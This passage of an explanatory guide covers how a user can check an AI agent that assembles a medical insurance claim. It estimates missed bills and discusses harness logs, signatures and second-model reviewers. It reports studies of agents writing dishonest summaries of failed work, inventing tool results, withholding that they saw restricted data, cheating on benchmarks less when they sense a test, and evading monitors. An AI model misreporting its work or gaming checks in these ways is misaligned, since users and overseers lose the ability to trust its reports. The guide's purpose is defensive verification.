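Omissions may well be the more common problem. Wisedocs' MLCR benchmark tests models on ten invented medical cases, each with 50 to 150 summaries of the kind that insurers' staff review. For *MLCR-AA*, Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark's 60 hardest questions three times on each model. Graders judge separately whether an answer contains anything wrong and whether it lacks anything important. The best score for accuracy is 98.9%, by GPT-6.2 Sol, but the best for completeness is only 64.8%, by Claude Sonnet 5.5. The highest overall pass rate is 43.9%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

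These questions require interpretation, such as explaining why surgeons gradually ruled out an operation, so the scores don't predict how many receipts an agent would miss. Models also grade the answers, and Wisedocs found that they disagree most on the hard questions. But the gap between accuracy and completeness is large, and checking a sample of the table can't reveal what the agent missed, because the table contains only what it found. If the agent missed 20 of 100 bills, all 80 lines in the table could still be correct.

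One remedy is to sample the documents that the agent excluded. This works poorly on a whole mailbox. If the user checks 60 of 5,000 excluded emails and finds no medical bills, the agent could still have missed up to about 240 bills, or 4.9% of the excluded emails, at 95% confidence. Sampling works better on a smaller group that is likely to contain mistakes, such as 300 messages that the search returned but the agent rejected. If the user checks 60 of those and finds no bills, the group contains at most 13 missed bills at the same confidence level. This check can't detect bills that the search never returned.

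A second remedy is to check whether the agent finds items the user already knows about. Before the agent starts, the user lists, say, 20 bills that they know are in their files, and doesn't tell the agent. If 16 of these appear in the table, the agent probably found about 80% of all bills, so a table of 80 lines suggests a true total of about 100. If all 20 appear, the agent could still be missing up to 13.9% of the bills, by the same formula as for the sample.

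The known bills have to be about as hard to find as the others. People tend to remember the expensive operation and forget the pharmacy receipt with a file name like "IMG_2041", so checking only for the bills they remember makes the agent's search look better than it was. A developer can instead plant invented receipts of varying difficulty in a test mailbox. Doing this in a real mailbox is risky, because an invented receipt that stays in the table becomes a false claim to the insurer.

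### Comparing two searches

The third remedy is to run two independent searches and see how much their results overlap. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

Suppose the first search finds 80 bills, the second finds 75, and 60 appear in both. The first search found 60 of the second search's 75 bills, or 80%. If the searches are independent, the first search should also have found about 80% of all the bills, so the total is about

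80 × 75 / 60 = 100

Together, the searches found 80 + 75 − 60 = 95 different bills, so about five are still missing. The estimated total has a standard error of about three bills, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 95 (none missing) to about 106. The method doesn't show where the missing bills are, but it helps the user decide whether to keep looking.

The estimate is reliable only if the searches are independent, and two runs of the same model are not. They are likely to use similar search words, skip similar folders and misread the same faded receipts. Suppose there are 100 bills, and 20 of them are photographs that the model can never read. Each run finds 90% of the other 80, or 72 bills, and about 65 bills appear in both runs. The estimated total is then 72 × 72 / 64.8 = 80. Together the runs found about 79 different bills, so the user would think one bill was missing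 when 21 were.

When two searches share a blind spot, they both miss the same bills. The remaining bills are easier to find, so the two sets of results overlap heavily and both searches look thorough. Rasheed and colleagues describe a related weakness in agents that review another agent's report. A reviewer working from the same evidence as the writer can confirm that the report is consistent but miss an earlier error.

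A second search using a model from another company may miss different documents, but not if both models depend on the same program to extract text from photographs. Starting the two searches from different records should help more. One could look for invoices in the mailbox, and the other could start from card payments in the bank statements and look for a bill to match each one. A physiotherapist whose emails never use the word "invoice" would still appear in the bank statements.

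Even these searches aren't fully independent. A large clinic that emails its invoices and takes cards is easy to find with both searches, which again makes the estimate too low. If patients instead mostly pay emailed invoices in cash and get only paper receipts for card payments, the two searches would overlap very little and the estimate would be too high.

If the user runs a second search with another company's model, a second provider also receives their mail and bank statements. To check the bank records without giving any more documents to an AI company, the user can download the year's transactions, sort them by payee in a spreadsheet on their own computer, and look for clinics and pharmacies that don't appear in the agent's table.

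## How to check what the agent did and what it reports

Comparing the table with the receipts shows whether the claim is right, but not how the agent produced it. The agent may have opened the therapist's notes or deleted a receipt without changing the table. The agent usually writes a summary when it finishes, such as "I checked your email, drive and bank statements and sent the claim." This is weak evidence of what it did, because the model writes the summary from whatever is left in its context, and nothing ensures that it matches what the tools did. The model's visible reasoning isn't enough either, because it isn't a complete record of what led the model to act.

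### How often agents give misleading reports

Anthropic's June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test of how honestly models summarise their work. The company took transcripts of coding sessions with clear failures, such as failing tests or features the agent never built, and asked each model to summarise the work as if the model had done it, sometimes adding praise. A summary counted as dishonest if it didn't mention the failures. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the card reports dishonest summary rates of 4.6% for the new model and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

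This is a large improvement, and Anthropic made the test harder by choosing transcripts in which the original model had misled the user. But the transcripts were shorter than real sessions with similar failures, and Anthropic says models are most likely to fail this way in long sessions. So the 4.6% is a poor estimate of how often an agent would hide a problem after reading sixty emails.

Two other tests in the card measured how often a model invents a result when it lacks something it needs. In the first, users asked for a task such as reading a file, but the model had no tool for it. Mythos 5 invented a result in 13% of cases, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.8. In the second, the request referred to something missing, such as an attachment, and the rates were 18% and 9%. Anthropic built the first test from cases in which an older model had invented results, so ordinary requests should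 cause fewer inventions. If a clinic's email says "invoice attached" but has no attachment, an agent filing a medical claim could invent the invoice's details.

The card's most relevant test for privacy gave models access to Anthropic's internal systems, with permissions loose enough that they might find answers they weren't supposed to see. Even when the instructions asked models to report this, Mythos 5 didn't in about a quarter of the episodes where it had seen such information. Claude models nearly always admitted it when asked afterwards. Every Claude model was less likely to mention using leaked information when the instructions called it "cheating". A neutral question, such as "Which files did you open outside the receipts folder?", is therefore worth asking, although the reply is still only the model's own account.

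Later models aren't clearly more honest. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to state things it knows are false. This could affect someone using a tax or insurance app, because the app's maker writes the model's instructions.

In November 2026, peralice reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark that offers tempting shortcuts, a third of Opus 5.5's rate. In some of these runs, the model described its solution using different numbers from those in its code. The descriptions were plausible enough that peralice first suspected a grading error.

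In one scenario reported in the same post, adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, but laboratory tests may make models look more honest than they are on real tasks. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

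### What a harness log can answer

The harness runs every tool call, so it can record each one without relying on the model. For the medical claim, such a log answers some questions well and others only partly:

| Question | What the log shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent open the therapist's emails? | Each message and file it opened | Whether their contents influenced the table |
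| What did the agent send to the insurer? | The address, text and attachments | Whether the insurer needed all of it |
| Did any receipts change or disappear? | Each edit, move and deletion the agent made with a tool | Changes by a program the agent ran, unless the harness tracks those too |
| Did data leave another way? | Web requests and uploads by the agent's tools | Requests by the user's browser, such as for an image in the answer |
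| Did the agent look everywhere? | Its search words and folders | Receipts that no search returned |
| Is the total right? | The calculation, if the agent ran it as code | Whether each bill belongs in the claim |

Few users will read hundreds of log entries, so the harness could use ordinary code to turn them into a short list of accounts opened, recipients and changes, and show it beside the agent's summary. If the agent reports that it checked the bank statements but the list shows the bank connector returned an error, the user can see the conflict immediately.

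A harness log can also have gaps. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found one in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents that accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness refused the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. For this or a similar reason, records from 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 lacked calls the model had made, and all of these records looked complete. Such gaps seem to be uncommon elsewhere. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

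### What a signature proves

Developers can protect a log with hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Changing even one character of the data changes the code. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. A digital signature also shows which secret key signed the record.

These methods can show that nobody has altered a record since it was sealed, but not that the record was true to begin with. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness called aider and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28. Similarly, a signed log that gives the claim's total as $1,940 does not show whether the agent counted a dental bill twice.

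Signatures are useful in a dispute about what someone authorised. *CATP* (2026) describes signed receipts that record an action, the decision to allow or refuse it, and the policy in force at the time. Such a receipt would disprove a later claim that the user had approved a different set of attachments. But it can't prove that the computer that issued it was trustworthy, or that the computer carried out the steps in the right order.

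Even if the insurer's system returns a signed acknowledgement, the user would still have to check that the insurer had opened a claim. According to *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026), verifying such a receipt authenticates the recipient's statement but doesn't establish that a person read the message or that the next step succeeded.

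### A record that the harness doesn't write

None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. They therefore built a second log outside the framework, which records every message between the framework and the model, every program that starts and every file that changes. Software then compares the two logs. Anything missing from the framework's log is an omission, and anything that appears only there is an invention or an alteration.

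In the strictest test, for which the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs, the method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It cannot check the content of the last tool result in a run, because the harness never sends that result back to the model. The outside log shows only whether the program that produced the result reported success or failure.

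People at home can't easily install such a system, but other companies already keep some records independently of the harness. The mail service's sent folder shows the address and attachments of the claim email. An agent with permission to move messages could move an email out of that folder, so the user should also check the bin. The sent folder doesn't show which emails the agent read, so the user has to trust the harness's record of that unless the mail service keeps its own log of the connector's requests.

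### Evidence that someone else can check again

A log records events, while a reviewer usually starts with a statement and wants to know what supports it. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes attaching a record to each important statement, with its source, the time and a way to repeat the check. The method divides statements into four types, which could apply to the medical claim like this:

| Type | Example | How to repeat the check |
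|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The invoice is for $85 | Fetch the invoice and compare the amount |
| Citation | The policy covers physiotherapy | Fetch the policy and find the quoted passage |
| Inference | The session falls in the policy year | Apply the same rule to the same dates |
| Analogy | An unfamiliar payment resembles last year's physiotherapy bills | Calculate the similarity again |

The result is "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". Ordinary code can check the first two types, and a hash of the source shows whether someone has changed it since. If a model judges an inference, a reviewer can inspect the inputs, but a second run may give a different verdict. The method can't detect an invoice that was false from the start. Kadaboina demonstrated it on an insurance decision with stand-in data, so its value in a real audit is still unknown.

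The same approach works for actions. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) gives an example in which an agent says it emailed a report, and the software rejects the statement because it can't retrieve the source the agent cited. For the medical claim, the agent could supply the sent email's identifier, and the harness could fetch that email before telling the user that the claim was sent.

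*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that uses a model to link an agent's conclusions to the files, actions and tests behind them. A reviewer of the medical claim could start at the total and work back through the calculation to each invoice. In one of the paper's two example sessions, the agent's final report mentioned one passing test run, but the trace showed that there had been two and which behaviour each had tested. The model can get links wrong, so the tool also gives access to the original records. The researchers didn't measure whether reviewers find more errors this way.

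Organising the evidence can matter as much as keeping it. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 records from agents that develop financial strategies. When the files were linked and sorted by stage of work, an AI auditor found all the evidence it was asked for, and software could replay all 44 decisions. When the same files were unsorted, the auditor found 43.2% of the evidence, and the software could not replay any of the decisions. Putting everything from the medical claim into one unsorted folder would probably help a reviewer very little.

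Missing records are harder to notice. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) addresses this by committing to a list of expected records before the work starts. In a test on 30 simulated hotel sales, Zhu and Chang withheld one final record, and the verifier reported that it couldn't confirm the set was complete. An agent's harness could similarly list the sixty emails a search returned and require an outcome for each, such as "included", "rejected" or "could not open". A photographed receipt that the software failed to read would then leave a visible gap, though a receipt that the search never returned would not. *ClaimReceipt* added only 0.021% to the model's running time, so the extra computing time is not a serious obstacle.

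### What a second model can catch

A second model can compare the agent's summary with the log and check statements that need interpretation. Providers already use models to review agents for their own purposes. OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool-using work outside the company for misaligned behaviour, such as exceeding what the user allowed, but reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. A user can't assume that this monitoring would detect an ordinary mistake, such as a missing receipt.

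Kadaboina tested groups of three reviewers on 100 correct programs and 100 versions with a planted fault:

| Reviewers | Votes needed to flag a program | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, three times | Any number | 98% | 51% |
| Three different Claude models | Two | 98% | 27% |
| Three different Claude models | Three | 88% | 10% |
| Models from three companies | Two | 98% | 47% |
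| Models from three companies | Three | 83% | 25% |

The three copies of Haiku gave identical verdicts, so they were no better than one. Different models with similar training can also share blind spots, as two searches for the same bills can, so one may confirm the other's mistake. Using several companies' models should make their errors less alike, but it didn't reduce false alarms in this test. The mixed-company group included the older GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, while the Claude group included the stronger Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the test can't separate the effects of shared training and ability. Some of the "correct" programs also had real faults that the original tests had missed.

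As with an action classifier, false alarms could outnumber correct warnings. If 4 of the 80 lines in the medical claim are wrong, a reviewer that performs as the Claude group did when two of three votes were enough to flag a line would flag about four wrong lines and 21 correct ones. Requiring all three votes would reduce the false alarms to about eight, but the group would sometimes miss a wrong line. These numbers are only an illustration, because checking bills differs from checking code.

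Reviewers are worse at noticing that a log itself is false. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. People did no better than the models, with a majority of three readers flagging 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

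The models also overestimated the share of their evidence that rested on something besides the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. A reviewer of the medical claim should therefore get the log and the receipts before the agent's explanation, if it gets the explanation at all.

Agreement between models can't replace agreement with people. In the same study, two people checked 33 of a model's judgments about agent frameworks and agreed with 26, or 79%. On a separate question about the same frameworks, a model from another company agreed with the first model in 15 of 16 cases. The questions differ, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But when three people regraded a sample of other answers, they were stricter than the models had been.

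A false document can mislead both the agent and its reviewer. Dai and colleagues had software change failed test results to passes before they reached the agent or the log. A reviewing model that also had the outside log of the agent's messages was still deceived, because the log contained the same false results. A separate record of how each program had ended revealed the falsification in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. Similarly, a bank statement with no matching payment could help reveal a false clinic invoice, while a second model that reads only the invoice adds little.

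An attacker can also write text to mislead the reviewer, such as a note saying that someone has already verified the invoice. In Kadaboina's test, misleading comments and similar changes reduced detection of faulty programs by at most 4.7 percentage points. This is mildly reassuring, but the test used only 30 programs and simple edits rather than attacks refined to fool the reviewers.

### The privacy cost of checking

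A complete log is another copy of the private documents. LEDGER copies the whole transcript, and Dai and colleagues' outside log contains everything the harness sent to the model, including the text of any email the agent opened. As they stored it, that log was 2.78 times the size of the records it was used to check. The therapist's note could then exist in the mailbox, the chat and two logs, and deleting the chat might not delete the logs.

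Deleting data early can also remove useful evidence. To check that nobody had altered their outside log, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the log. Under zero retention, the provider would have had no copies to compare.

The harness can reduce the privacy risk of its logs by recording less. To show which emails the agent opened, it can record each message's identifier, the time it was opened and a hash of its contents, rather than the text. Search words and file names would still need protection, since they can also reveal private information such as a diagnosis.

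An ordinary hash doesn't hide a value that someone can guess. There are only 100,000 possible amounts from one cent to $1,000, so a computer can hash them all in less than a second and find the one whose hash matches that of the amount on a bill. Zhu and Chang avoid this by combining each value with a long random secret before hashing it. Someone without the secret can't test guesses, but an auditor who receives both the secret and the value can confirm that they produce the recorded hash.

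Zhu and Chang's system also encrypts the private details for a chosen auditor. Without those details, a reviewer could confirm that all 30 records existed but couldn't check the financial results. The medical claim could be checked the same way, with one person confirming that every email has a recorded outcome and another seeing the diagnoses only if there is a dispute. The encryption protects the data from the operator only if someone else holds the key, and in the prototype one operator held all the keys.

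A reviewer rarely needs the whole mailbox to check an agent's work. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, the model that checks an interpretive statement sees only the statement and the passage it cites. This would let a reviewer check a physiotherapy bill without seeing the daughter's records, but the reviewer couldn't find bills the agent had missed. Exact comparisons, such as whether an amount matches a receipt, can run on the user's computer without a model. A small local model could handle some of the other checks, but it would probably make more mistakes than a large one.

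The user also has to decide how long to keep the log. A reasonable compromise is to store it on their own computer until the insurer has paid and any deadline for a dispute has passed. Deleting it sooner would protect the daughter better, but the family would have less evidence that the agent sent her bill if the insurer later denied receiving it.
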